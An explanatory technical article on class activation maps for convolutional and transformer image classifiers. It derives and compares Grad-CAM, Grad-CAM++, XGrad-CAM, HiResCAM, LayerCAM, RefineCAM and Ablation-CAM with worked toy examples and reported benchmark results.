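# Class activation maps: how they are computed, where they fail and how they are compared

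## What an activation map is

A class activation map is a heatmap that shows which parts of an image raised a neural network's score for a particular class, such as "train" or "husky". The method works on convolutional networks, which are image classifiers that pass a picture through many layers of small sliding filters. The user picks an image and a class, and software combines numbers the network has already computed and overlays the result on the image in colour, usually red where support for the class is strongest. Developers use the maps to look for faults in classifiers, including medical ones. Others use them as a cheaper substitute for hand-drawn outlines when training software to mark the exact shape of objects.

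Zhou, Khosla and colleagues introduced class activation mapping in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (2015). Many variants have followed. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026) reviews 57 papers that propose, refine or analyse such maps, all from a restricted set of publishers.

### From pixels to class scores

A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels enters the network as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. The first layer slides filters, which are small blocks of numbers learned in training, over these grids. At each position the network multiplies the filter's numbers by the pixel values beneath them and adds up the products, so the result is large where the local pattern matches the filter. Each filter's results form a grid called a *feature map*, or *channel*. Most networks then apply ReLU, a function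 that replaces negative values with zero. The next layer runs its own filters over these maps, and so on through dozens of layers. Early filters respond to edges and textures, and later ones to wheels, faces or whole objects. Along the way, the maps become lower in resolution and greater in number.

ResNet-34, a common classifier, ends with 512 feature maps of 7 × 7 cells for an image of this size. A^k denotes the k-th map, and A^k_ij denotes its value in row i and column j. Each cell corresponds to a patch of 32 × 32 pixels, but its value depends on a much wider area because every layer combines neighbouring cells from the layer before.

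Two short steps lead from these maps to a prediction. *Global average pooling* replaces each map by its mean, which leaves 512 numbers. A final layer then multiplies each mean by a learned weight and adds up the products, with a separate set of weights for each class. The sum for class c is the *class score*, or logit, s_c. Scores can be any size and can be negative. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities that add up to one:

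$$p_c = \frac{e^{s_c}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Gradients matter for nearly every later method. The *gradient* of a score with respect to a number inside the network is the rate at which the score changes when that number changes slightly and the others stay fixed. If the gradient at a cell is 0.5, raising the cell by 0.01 raises the score by about 0.005. Standard software computes the gradients for all cells in a single backward pass through the network.

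### The original map

Zhou and colleagues noticed that a network with this ending already contains a map for every class. Let w_k^c be the weight that connects channel k to class c, and Z the number of cells in a feature map (49 in the case above). Then

$$s_c = \sum_k w_k^c \left( \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}^k \right)$$

$$\phantom{s_c} = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \left( \sum_k w_k^c A_{ij}^k \right)$$

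The second line only changes the order of addition. The first line averages each channel over the image and then combines the channels; the second combines the channels within one cell and then averages over the cells. The bracket in the second line is a single number per cell, M^c_ij, and the grid of these numbers is the class activation map. Its mean is the class score. Zhou and colleagues pool with a sum instead of a mean, which only rescales the map. They also set the final layer's bias to zero. (The bias is a constant that many networks add to each class score whatever the image, and where it exists it belongs to no cell.)

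A toy network with three channels of 2 × 2 cells illustrates the arithmetic. The input image shows a train. The carriage fills the top row, with a bit of road behind it on the right, and the rails fill the bottom row. One channel responds to rails, one to carriages and one to roads, though channels in real networks rarely separate objects this cleanly.

| | Rails | Carriage | Road | Map for "train" |
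|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight for "train" | 2 | 1 | −2 | |
| Top left | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Top right | 0 | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| Bottom left | 4 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Bottom right | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Mean | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 3 |

Pooling first gives 2 × 1.5 + 1 × 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 3, and averaging the four cells of the map also gives 12 / 4 = 3. The gradient of the score at any cell of the rails channel is 2 / 4 = 0.5, the channel's weight divided by the number of cells. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (Draelos and Carin, 2020) derives this relation for the general case. The weights of the original map therefore equal the gradients multiplied by a constant.

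The map splits up a class's score, which is not quite the same as the prediction. Suppose the toy network has one other class, "bus", with weights of −1, 2 and 1. Its score is 1, and softmax gives "train" a probability of 0.88. Now add 4 to the carriage weight for both classes. The scores rise to 7 and 5, but their difference is still 2, so the probability is still 0.88. The map for "train", however, now has values of 10 and 6 in the top row and 8 and 4 in the bottom row, so its brightest cell has moved from the rails to the carriage. Oh and Noh (2025) prove in *Beyond Softmax* that adding a constant to one channel's weights for all classes leaves every probability unchanged but changes the map wherever that channel is active. The usual training loss depends only on the probabilities, so it is the same for both versions of the toy network.

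Splitting up the probability instead does not give each cell an exact share in an ordinary network. Chowdhury, Liao and colleagues (2024) point out in *CAPE* that applying softmax to each cell and then averaging gives a different result from averaging first. They train a replacement output layer whose probabilities do add up over cells, while Oh and Noh add a second output layer that makes a separate yes-or-no prediction for each class. In both cases, the map describes the new output layer rather than the original one.

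The original method also requires a network that ends in global average pooling and a single layer. Draelos and Carin note that ResNet, GoogLeNet and DenseNet do, but older designs such as AlexNet and VGG have several layers after the last feature maps. Zhou and colleagues replaced those layers with pooling and a single layer, then retrained the networks. On ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 object classes, the share of images whose top prediction was wrong rose from 31.2% to 33.4% for VGG and from 42.6% to 51.1% for AlexNet. Adding two convolutional layers lowered AlexNet's error to 44.9%.

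Later methods keep the sum over channels and look for weights that need no such surgery. Most of them fit one formula:

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\left( \sum_k w_k^c A^k \right)$$

According to Eshghi and colleagues, the methods differ mostly in how they estimate the weights and which layer they take the feature maps from. The best-known successor, *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016), computes the weights from gradients.

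### From the grid to the picture

Turning the grid of sums into the picture people see takes several steps, each with a drawback. *Grad-CAM class activation visualization* (fchollet, 2020), a code example on the website of the programming library Keras, gives a widely used recipe. It sets negative cells to zero, divides by the largest value, converts the numbers to colours, enlarges the result to the size of the photograph and adds it to the photograph at 40% strength. Other implementations enlarge the grid before scaling the values, or also subtract the smallest value.

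**ReLU removes negative evidence.** In the toy map, the top right cell changes from −2 to 0, so it now looks as if it had no effect on the score. The mean of the remaining values is 3.5, which no longer equals the score. Selvaraju and colleagues argue that negative areas probably belong to other classes. They report that without ReLU, the maps sometimes highlight more than the class in question and locate objects less well. This justifies using ReLU to locate the train, but the step also hides the road, which kept the score from being higher. To show such regions, Selvaraju and colleagues reverse the sign of the gradients and produce a separate map that highlights what lowers the score.

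**Scaling removes the absolute size of the values.** After scaling, the toy map has 0.25 and 0 in the top row and 1 and 0.5 in the bottom row. Halving every activation in the network would lower the score from 3 to 1.5 but leave the picture unchanged. Any map with at least one positive cell reaches full red somewhere, even if the evidence is weak.

A clear activation map for a class does not mean that the network gives that class a high probability. Selvaraju and colleagues imperceptibly altered a photograph of a boxer dog and a cat until the VGG-16 network gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999 and "boxer" one of about 10⁻²⁰. The Grad-CAM maps for the dog and the cat still highlighted the right animals, which Selvaraju and colleagues present as robustness to adversarial noise. The maps were robust in that sense, but they did not reflect the change in the network's prediction.

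Maps for different classes are also hard to compare. Chowdhury and colleagues show maps for "Siberian husky" and "Alaskan malamute" on the same dog, and the two maps highlight much the same regions. Subtracting one from the other reveals little, because each has been scaled to its own maximum. Scaling both to a shared maximum would make the colours comparable, but they would still not measure contributions to the probability.

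**Upsampling hides the loss of spatial detail.** A 7 × 7 map has 49 values, but the enlarged version covers 50,176 pixels. The usual method, bilinear interpolation, fills each pixel with an average of the nearest cells, weighted by distance. This blending creates the smooth contours in the picture, so they give no information about an object's outline. The network lost that detail earlier, when it downsampled its feature maps.

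To get finer maps, Zhou and colleagues removed the last layers of GoogLeNet, so that its final maps had 14 × 14 cells instead of 7 × 7. They then drew a box from each map and counted an error unless one of the network's five best guesses had both the right class and a well-placed box. The error rate fell from 49.3% to 43.0%, even though the altered network was slightly worse at classifying the object. They attributed the improvement to the finer grid, which is plausible, but they had also added a convolutional layer and trained the network further, so the comparison does not isolate the cause.

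### Faithful, well placed or convincing

The toy network recognises trains mainly by the tracks. The right map for such a network depends on which of three questions the map is meant to answer.

*Faithfulness* is how well the map shows what the network used. Draelos and Carin discuss this case and conclude that the map should highlight the tracks. The toy map does so, with 12 of its 14 units of positive evidence on the rails. *Localisation* is how well the map overlaps the object that people have marked. The toy map does badly on this measure because the carriage is in the top row and the map's brightest cell is in the bottom row. A map can also be judged by whether it looks convincing. A viewer who expects the train to be highlighted may well decide that the software is broken.

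Another method might colour the carriage red. Its map would localise the train and convince most viewers, but it would misrepresent what the network relied on. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), which discusses language models, calls this convincing quality *plausibility* and warns against confusing it with faithfulness. It suggests that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. That seems right for images as well, because a developer who sees the red carriage has no reason to check how the network handles a train in a shed with no track in view.

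Networks can rely on cues outside the object they classify. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, grouped a classifier's heatmaps across a whole dataset and found that it identified some aeroplanes by the artificial padding at the edge of the image, which for aeroplanes was mostly plain blue. When they changed how the padding was made, the classifier's output changed strongly. A faithful map of those predictions has to highlight the border, even though it contains no aeroplane.

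Railway tracks also cause errors when class activation maps are used to outline trains. In *Railroad is not a Train*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2021) used the maps to outline objects in PASCAL VOC, a standard collection of photographs. For every 100 train pixels the maps correctly included, they also included 11 pixels of railway. The overlap with the true outline, measured as the shared area divided by the combined area, was 52.9%. When Lee and colleagues trained a classifier with additional guidance from a separate program that picks out foreground objects, the railway pixels fell to 2 per 100 and the overlap rose to 78.1%.

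This is a clear gain for outlining trains. It is little evidence of how well the maps explain a classifier's decisions, because the extra training produced a different classifier with different maps. The 11 stray pixels also don't show whether the first classifier relied on the tracks. Its maps may have extended onto the tracks because the rails raised the score, or because coarse cells at the bottom of the train also covered some rail.

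Draelos and Carin conclude from cases like these that overlap with a marked object should never count as evidence that an explanation method is correct. Using it that way assumes that the classifier relies on the object, which is often in doubt. But if a map's faithfulness has been established by other means, they accept low overlap as a sign that the classifier relies on the background or on objects that tend to appear nearby.

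To locate objects, Zhou and colleagues kept the cells above 20% of a map's maximum and drew a box around the largest connected region. With some further rules for choosing boxes, their best network had an error rate of 37.1% on the ImageNet localisation test, although it was trained without boxes. AlexNet, trained with boxes, had 34.2%. These results show that the maps often find the object. The claim that the network *used* the object depends on the algebra of the rearranged sum, which is exact for cells of the last layer but less reliable for the pixels underneath them.

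## Weighting feature maps by gradients

Networks like VGG lack the channel weights that the original map needs, because they send every cell separately into further layers. Gradients are an obvious replacement, since the original weights equal the gradients up to a constant. But there is one gradient for each cell in a channel, and the original formula needs a single weight for the whole channel. Five widely used methods handle this mismatch differently.

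A very small classifier brings out the differences. It has two channels of 2 × 2 cells, followed by one linear layer that has its own weight for every cell and no bias:

$$A^1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \quad A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 3 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad W^1 = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad W^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

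The top left cell adds 4 × 1 = 4 to the score, the top right cell adds 1 × 3 = 3 and the bottom left cell subtracts 1 × 1 = 1, giving a total of 6. The bottom right cell has a weight of zero in both channels, so activations there don't affect the score, even though channel 1 is most active there. Because the layer is linear, the gradient at each cell is the weight at that cell.

### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju and colleagues replace the gradients of each channel by their mean and use it as the channel weight:

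$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial s_c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\left( \sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k \right)$$

The user picks a class and a layer, runs the image through the network once, and backpropagates the gradient of the class score to that layer. The network does not have to change. The method also works for outputs other than class scores, and Selvaraju and colleagues use it to make maps for the words of an image caption and for answers to questions about a picture.

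The method was designed to avoid retraining the network, and it does so with little loss of localisation accuracy. On the ImageNet localisation test, with one guess per image, its maps from an unaltered VGG-16 had an error rate of 56.5%, compared with 57.2% for the original class activation maps from a retrained VGG-16. With five guesses, the retrained network did slightly better, with an error rate of 45.1% compared with 46.4%.

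In the small classifier, channel 1 has a mean gradient of 4 / 4 = 1. In channel 2 the gradients of 1 and −1 cancel, so its weight is 0. The Grad-CAM map is therefore channel 1 unchanged, [1 0 / 0 2], with the slash separating the rows. It wrongly assigns 0 to the top right cell, which supplied half of the final score, and the highest value to the bottom right cell, which the classifier does not use.

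Draelos and Carin trace such errors to the averaging step. Multiplying a channel by a single number preserves its pattern of high and low cells, or inverts the pattern if the number is negative. Averaging therefore discards differences in the size and sign of the gradients between cells. *Axiomatic Explanations for Visual Search, Retrieval, and Similarity Learning* (2021) describes the problem as a violation of the dummy axiom, which requires that an input with no effect on the output receive no credit. Grad-CAM can violate this axiom whenever gradients vary from cell to cell.

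### Grad-CAM++

*Grad-CAM++* (Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues, 2018) aims to correct two other faults in Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM highlighted some dogs only faintly in photographs that contained several, and its heatmap often covered only part of the body when a photograph showed a single animal.

They explain the first fault with an invented example. Three channels, each with 80 cells, respond to different parts or views of an object and are active in 15, 4 and 2 cells. The gradient is 1 wherever a channel is active and 0 elsewhere, so the Grad-CAM weights are 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80. The smallest region therefore appears less than one-seventh as bright as the largest, although each of its cells affects the class score just as much.

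Their remedy is a weighted sum of the positive gradients, with a separate coefficient for every cell:

$$w_k^c = \sum_{i,j} \alpha_{ij}^{kc} \, \mathrm{ReLU}\left( \frac{\partial Y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k} \right)$$

Despite the coefficients for single cells, the result is still one weight per channel. To find the coefficients, Chattopadhyay and colleagues start from the equation behind the original map, in which the score equals the channel weights times the summed channels. They insert the expression above for the weights, differentiate twice with respect to one cell and solve for α. The solution contains second and third derivatives, which are zero in a network made of linear layers and ReLUs. They therefore set Y equal to e raised to the class score, because the exponential has derivatives of every order. Write g for the gradient of the plain class score at a cell and S_k for the sum of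 all activations in the channel. The coefficient becomes

$$\alpha_{ij}^{kc} = \frac{g^2}{2g^2 + S_k \, g^3} = \frac{1}{2 + S_k \, g}$$

Cancelling g² gives the second form, in which each cell with a positive gradient adds g / (2 + S_k g) to the channel weight. (The exponential also multiplies every weight by the same factor, but scaling the map removes it.) Channel 1 of the small classifier has S = 3 and one positive gradient of 4, so its weight is 4 / 14, or about 0.29. Channel 2 has S = 4 and one positive gradient of 1, so its weight is 1 / 6, or about 0.17. The map is about [0.29 0.50 / 0.17 0.57]. The top right cell appears again, but the unused bottom right cell is still the brightest.

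As g grows, a cell's contribution levels off at 1 / S_k. If the classifier's weight at the top left cell rises from 4 to 40, the score rises from 6 to 42, but the weight of channel 1 rises only from 0.29 to 0.33. When gradients are large, Grad-CAM++ therefore mostly divides each channel by its total activation. This evens out large and small regions, as intended, but loses most of the information about how strongly the classifier relies on each one.

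The derivation also starts from an equation that holds for networks with global average pooling, where the fault in the invented case does not arise. In those networks the gradient is the same in every cell of a channel, active or not, so the size of a region has no effect on its Grad-CAM weight. The second fault, partial coverage, concerns localisation more than faithfulness.

### XGrad-CAM

The complaint in Fu, Hu and colleagues (2020), *Axiom-based Grad-CAM*, was that the existing methods produced reasonable pictures without much theory behind them. They proposed two conditions. *Conservation* requires the cells of the map to add up to the class score. *Sensitivity* requires each channel's share of the map to add up to the drop in the score when that channel is removed. The weights that follow from these conditions average the gradients in proportion to the activation at each cell:

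$$w_k^c = \sum_{i,j} \frac{A_{ij}^k}{\sum_{l,m} A_{lm}^k} \, \frac{\partial s_c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}$$

The formula relies on the fact that a network whose only nonlinear steps are ReLU-type behaves like a linear function plus a constant near any given image. The class score therefore equals gradient times activation, summed over all cells and channels of a layer, plus a term from the biases. Fu and colleagues published a program for checking this equation for any class.

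In the small classifier, channel 1 gets a weight of 4 / 3 ≈ 1.33 and channel 2 gets (3 − 1) / 4 = 0.5. The map is [1.33 1.5 / 0.5 2.67], and its cells add up to the score, 6. Removing channel 1 lowers the score by 4 and removing channel 2 lowers it by 2, and each drop equals the sum of that channel's share of the map. Both conditions hold exactly, but the brightest cell is again the one that has no influence on the score.

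This is because the conditions apply to whole channels. XGrad-CAM adds up what a channel contributed to the score and spreads the total over the channel's cells in proportion to their activation. Channel 1 contributed 4, all of it from the top left, but two thirds of its activation is at the bottom right, so XGrad-CAM assigns two thirds of the contribution there.

Dividing by a channel's total activation causes a further problem in networks that allow negative activations. If a channel contains 2 and −1.9, the total is 0.1 and the weight can become very large. In *SVD-Fusion CAM*, Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026) tested several methods on brain scans with EfficientNet-B1, which uses the Swish activation function instead of ReLU. They divided the share of each map inside the tumour by the share of the image the tumour occupied, so a uniform map would score 1. Grad-CAM had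 a median score of 1.65, while XGrad-CAM had 0.65, worse than a uniform map. They do not extend this criticism to the ReLU networks for which Fu and colleagues derived XGrad-CAM.

### HiResCAM and LayerCAM

HiResCAM drops the averaging. Draelos and Carin multiply each activation by the gradient at the same cell and then add up the channels:

$$L_{ij}^c = \sum_k \frac{\partial s_c}{\partial A_{ij}^k} \, A_{ij}^k$$

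XGrad-CAM adds up these same products within each channel, but HiResCAM leaves each product in its own cell. In the small classifier the map is [4 3 / −1 0], which matches each cell's contribution to the score, including the zero at the bottom right. Draelos and Carin prove that this match holds for any network with a single linear layer after its last feature maps. HiResCAM stands for High-Resolution Class Activation Mapping, though its map has no more cells than a Grad-CAM map from the same layer.

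Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *LayerCAM*, had another aim. They wanted maps precise enough for outlining objects, which meant using shallower layers with finer grids. Their weights are also gradients at single cells, but only the positive ones:

$$L_{ij}^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\left( \sum_k \mathrm{ReLU}\left( \frac{\partial s_c}{\partial A_{ij}^k} \right) A_{ij}^k \right)$$

For the small classifier this gives [4 3 / 0 0].

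| Method | Weights of channels 1 and 2 | Map | Sum of cells | Brightest cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1 and 0 | [1 0 / 0 2] | 3 | Bottom right |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.29 and 0.17 | [0.29 0.50 / 0.17 0.57] | 1.52 | Bottom right |
| XGrad-CAM | 1.33 and 0.50 | [1.33 1.50 / 0.50 2.67] | 6 | Bottom right |
| HiResCAM | One per cell | [4 3 / −1 0] | 6 | Top left |
| LayerCAM | One per cell, never negative | [4 3 / 0 0] | 7 | Top left |

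No choice of channel weights could reproduce the HiResCAM map here. The bottom right cell is active only in channel 1, where it is twice as active as the top left cell, so any positive weight for that channel makes the bottom right cell brighter than the top left. *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* (Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau, 2024) reviews the formulas of Grad-CAM and five of its successors. All except HiResCAM apply one coefficient to a whole channel, which is a problem if later layers use different parts of the channel differently.

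After the usual ReLU, the HiResCAM and LayerCAM pictures of this example look the same. They differ when some channels in a cell raise the score and others lower it. In the toy train network described earlier, the top right cell contains some carriage, which supports "train", and some road, which counts against it more. HiResCAM gives that cell a negative value, as the original map does. LayerCAM discards the road's negative gradient and shows the cell as support for "train". LayerCAM can therefore highlight a cell that lowered the score overall, which matters more when debugging a classifier than when outlining trains.

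The practical difference between these methods depends on the network and the layer. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues point out that the last block of a ResNet feeds directly into global average pooling, so the gradient is identical at every cell of a channel. Grad-CAM and HiResCAM therefore produce the same map at that layer. XGrad-CAM does too, because a weighted average of identical gradients equals that gradient. Grad-CAM++ and LayerCAM still differ from the other three because they ignore negative gradients. The choice between Grad-CAM and HiResCAM matters for networks like VGG, and for any network at an earlier layer.

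### Choosing the layer

All of these formulas work on any convolutional layer. A shallow layer (one near the input) may have 56 × 56 cells, while the deepest has 7 × 7. Selvaraju and colleagues recommend the last convolutional layer as the best compromise. Its channels respond to parts of objects rather than to edges, and it still has a spatial grid, which the fully connected layers after it lack. When they moved to shallower layers of a ResNet, the maps for different classes became much harder to tell apart.

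Shallow maps are noisy for at least two reasons. Their channels respond to simple patterns that many objects share, and their gradients have passed back through many layers, which tends to turn them into something like white noise (*shattered gradients*). Better weights can address only the second problem, but *Relevance-CAM* (Lee, 2021) suggests that this can help. It used weights designed to withstand shattered gradients and found class-specific features even in the shallow layers of some networks.

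Weighting each cell separately should help most in shallow layers. A channel that responds to vertical edges will be active on both a train and the fence beside it, so a single weight for the whole channel highlights both. Using the gradient at each cell can highlight the train's edges without the fence's. This lets Jiang and colleagues compute LayerCAM maps at several depths and merge them, taking the rough location from the deep maps and the detail from the shallow ones.

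Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues tested whether merging maps from different layers helps by itself. They scaled the maps from a fine and a coarse layer to the same range, enlarged them to the size of the image and took a weighted average. They tried this with two schemes for weighting the feature maps. One reduces the gradients to a single weight per channel. Their own scheme keeps a separate weight for each cell but retains only the dominant patterns in the gradients, which places it between Grad-CAM and HiResCAM.

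On 859 brain scans with tumours, merging in a finer layer raised the share of maps whose brightest point lay inside the tumour from 25.8% to 43.3% when each cell had its own weight. With one weight per channel, the share fell from 20.5% to 18.7%. On 1,401 PASCAL VOC photographs, where most objects are large, merging raised the share by 3.6 points with cell weights and by half a point with channel weights. Adding a finer layer can therefore make a map worse if the weights ignore position.

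### Multiplying maps from different layers

Averaging lets noise from the shallow layer through at reduced strength. Multiplication is stricter. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Shallow Feature Matters for Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, multiplied shallow and deep feature maps to filter out background noise. Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, apply the same idea to finished activation maps and call the method RefineCAM. The user picks a shallow layer l, computes a map there and at each deeper layer in a chosen list, enlarges them all to the size of the image and multiplies them pixel by pixel:

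$$L_{\mathrm{Refine}}^c = \prod_{l' \geq l} L_{l'}^c$$

Multiplying the maps gives 0.09 for a pixel with 0.9 in the shallow map and 0.1 in the deep one, and 0.72 for a pixel with 0.8 and 0.9. Only places that every layer highlights stay bright. The drawback is that a region missing from one map is also missing from the product, even if the other maps highlight it.

Domeniconi and colleagues tested RefineCAM on 1,000 ImageNet images with four networks. They scored the maps with ARCC, a composite measure that is higher when a map ranks influential pixels first, is compact and stays stable when the image is masked with the map itself. The table gives the score of the map from the shallowest layer, then the score after refinement. Among the base methods, Score-CAM finds channel weights without gradients, ShapleyCAM computes them using game theory, and Guided Grad-CAM multiplies a Grad-CAM map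 by a pixel-level gradient image.

| Base method | VGG11 | ResNet18 | ConvNeXt-Tiny | Swin-Tiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.22 → 0.27 | 0.37 → 0.51 | 0.47 → 0.65 | 0.15 → 0.07 |
| LayerCAM | 0.28 → 0.29 | 0.52 → 0.55 | 0.58 → 0.64 | 0.30 → 0.27 |
| Score-CAM | 0.24 → 0.29 | 0.37 → 0.54 | 0.34 → 0.35 | 0.41 → 0.50 |
| ShapleyCAM | 0.44 → 0.49 | 0.42 → 0.57 | 0.42 → 0.48 | 0.28 → 0.09 |
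| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.42 → 0.37 | 0.51 → 0.44 | 0.39 → 0.36 | 0.28 → 0.19 |

On the three convolutional networks, refinement improved every method except Guided Grad-CAM, which got worse on all three. On Swin-Tiny, a vision transformer, four of the five methods got worse, and ShapleyCAM fell from 0.28 to 0.09. The paper does not explain these losses. Some of the Swin maps may have been poor before refinement, in which case multiplying by even one of them would degrade the result.

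The comparison also favors RefineCAM because it starts from the shallowest layer, where these methods are known to be noisy. The table has no scores for the deepest layer, which most people use, so it shows that deep layers can clean up a shallow map but not that the result is better than an ordinary deep one.

A smaller experiment on 100 images compared multiplication with the geometric mean, which is a root of the same product. Multiplication had a higher ARCC for four of the five methods, for example 0.74 against 0.70 with LayerCAM. Taking a root does not change the order of the pixels, so the difference must come from how sharply the values fall off. The result is therefore not evidence that multiplication picks out better regions, though Domeniconi and colleagues suggest that it filters noise better.

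### Counting the cells a target covers

Fine layers are not always worth the trouble. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues propose a rule for deciding in advance, based on how many cells the object of interest covers. If it takes up a fraction ρ of the image and the layer has H × W cells, the number is

$$n = \rho \, H W$$

They recommend adding a finer layer when n is below about four at the deepest layer. On a 7 × 7 grid, four cells cover 8% of the image, the area of a 64 × 64 pixel square in a 224 × 224 image.

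Pituitary tumours show why the number of grid cells an object covers matters. In the brain scans, they occupied 1.4% of the image on average, or 0.9 cells on the deepest layer's 8 × 8 grid. The brightest point of the single-layer map fell inside the tumour in 7.3% of cases. Adding a 30 × 30 layer, on which the tumours cover 12.7 cells, raised this to 27.7%. In the photographs, merging layers raised the share of maps whose brightest point fell inside the object by 21 percentage points for objects below 5% of the image and by 1 point for those above 35%.

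The threshold of four cells is less well supported than the trend. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues argue that the brightest point of an enlarged map lies at the centre of a cell, so an object should span two cells in each direction, or four cells in all, to be sure of containing a centre. But the centres are one cell apart, so an object one cell wide and one cell high contains a centre, which would put the threshold nearer to one cell than to four.

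They also report that the benefit of merging changed sign between 3.3 and 4.5 cells on two measures, the share of the map inside the object's box and the map's overlap with the box. The position of the brightest point, which the geometric argument is about, improved at every size. The cell counts are averages over progressively smaller subsets of the photographs, so they do not show the size at which merging stops helping for an individual object. Four cells is a reasonable rule of thumb, but so far only results from two datasets and two closely related networks support it.

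Even when a tumour covers enough cells, the map may be poorly placed. Gliomas, another kind of brain tumour, covered 2.5 cells on the deepest grid, and meningiomas, also brain tumours, covered 3.0. The merged maps were 4.2 times as concentrated on meningiomas as a uniform map would be, but only 1.7 times as concentrated on gliomas. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues suggest that the classifier may recognise gliomas partly by changes in the surrounding tissue, outside the marked area.

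### Vision transformers

Vision transformers have no convolutional feature maps, so users have to decide what to use instead. A transformer cuts the image into patches and represents each by a list of numbers called a token. In every layer, an operation called attention adds information to each token from all the others. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (Wall, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes six places in each layer that could supply a substitute for feature maps. The user must also choose whether to weight by the average gradient over the patch tokens or by the gradient of the class token, an extra token that the standard design uses to make its prediction. Attention runs in several parallel heads, which the user has to combine, and the tokens have to be arranged back into a grid. A token from a deep layer may contain information from the whole image, so its position in the grid is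 a weaker guide to where the evidence was. In the last layer, maps weighted by patch-token gradients can come out almost blank, because only the class token goes on to the classifier. Wall and colleagues count well over 100 plausible maps for a single image, class and standard transformer. Of 175 papers they found that apply Grad-CAM or a related method to transformers, 101 cited only methods designed for convolutional networks, and just 26 justified their adaptation or cited earlier work that had made one.

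## Weighting feature maps without gradients

Gradients describe the effect of only very small changes in an activation, so they can be a poor guide to how much it contributed to the output. Suppose a later layer turns an activation a into the output 1 − ReLU(1 − a), which rises with a until a reaches 1 and then stays flat, an effect called *saturation*. At a = 2 the gradient is 0, so a gradient-based method gives the channel no weight, even though setting a to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

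It also happens in real classifiers. The supplement to *Ablation-CAM* (Desai and Ramaswamy, 2020) shows five photographs that saturate the class outputs of VGG-16. Four of them contain two kinds of object, such as a horse and a person, and in those the Grad-CAM map for one class also highlights the other. The five examples were chosen, so they don't show how common the fault is.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) add in *Score-CAM* that gradients in deep networks are noisy and that a large Grad-CAM weight does not guarantee a large contribution. For one image, they took three channels with Grad-CAM weights of 0.035, 0.027 and 0.021, and gave the network only the region highlighted by each channel in turn. The channel with the largest weight raised the score least. This is weak evidence that the gradients are at fault, because a channel's contribution also depends on its activations. A weakly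 active channel can have a large weight and contribute little even when its gradients are exactly right.

Byun and Lee (2022) point out in *Recipro-CAM* that gradient methods also need a trainable model, which limits their use in software for running finished models, such as ONNX and OpenVINO.

### Removing a channel

Ablation-CAM replaces the gradient with an experiment. The user runs the image through the network once and stores the feature maps of the chosen layer. Software then sets one channel to zero, runs the remaining layers again and records the new class score. It repeats this for every channel, so the last layer of ResNet-50, with 2,048 channels, needs 2,048 partial runs. If s_c^(k) is the score without channel k, the channel's weight is the relative fall:

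$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{s_c - s_c^{(k)}}{s_c}$$

In the small classifier with two channels, the score of 6 falls by 4 for the first channel and by 2 for the second. Dividing these falls by the score gives weights of about 0.67 and 0.33, and the map is [0.67 1 / 0.33 1.33]. Both falls are measured correctly, but the brightest cell is still the bottom right one, which the classifier ignores. If the class score is negative, dividing by it also reverses the sign of every weight, so channels that support the class count against it.

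Ablation-CAM also differs from the original class activation map in networks where the original needs no repair. Under global average pooling, removing channel k lowers the score by the classifier weight times the channel's mean activation, Ā^k, which gives

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{w_k^c \, \bar{A}^k}{s_c}$$

The original method multiplies each feature map by w_k^c alone, whereas Ablation-CAM multiplies it by a weight that also depends on the map's activation. Activation therefore affects the result twice, which favours channels that are active over much of the image.

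For the toy train network, the falls are 3 for rails, 1 for carriage and −1 for road. Dividing by the score of 3 gives weights of 1, 0.33 and −0.33, and a map of [0.67 0 / 4 2]. The original map was [2 −2 / 8 4]. The top right cell, where the road counted against "train", has changed from −2 to 0 because the road channel is active in only one cell, and its low mean activation shrinks its weight. Dividing each fall by the channel's mean activation would restore the original weights. In the small classifier, the same correction using total activation gives 1.33 and 0.5, the XGrad-CAM weights.

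The difference seems to matter little on average. Desai and Ramaswamy showed networks only the top 20% of pixels in each map. On ResNet-50, confidence fell by an average of 31.0% with Ablation-CAM and 31.7% with Grad-CAM. On AlexNet, it fell by 76.4% and 80.7%. Desai and Ramaswamy had expected near-equal results on ResNet-50 because it lacks AlexNet's stack of fully connected layers. That makes sense, since the class score cannot saturate without those layers. The ResNet-50 maps still differed, with Ablation-CAM doing better on 40% of images and Grad-CAM on 35%.

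### Sharing credit between channels

Weighting channels by removing them one at a time fails when channels duplicate each other. Suppose the output is 1 − ReLU(1 − a₁ − a₂) and both activations are 2. Removing either channel leaves the output at 1, so both get a weight of zero, even though removing them together lowers the output to 0.

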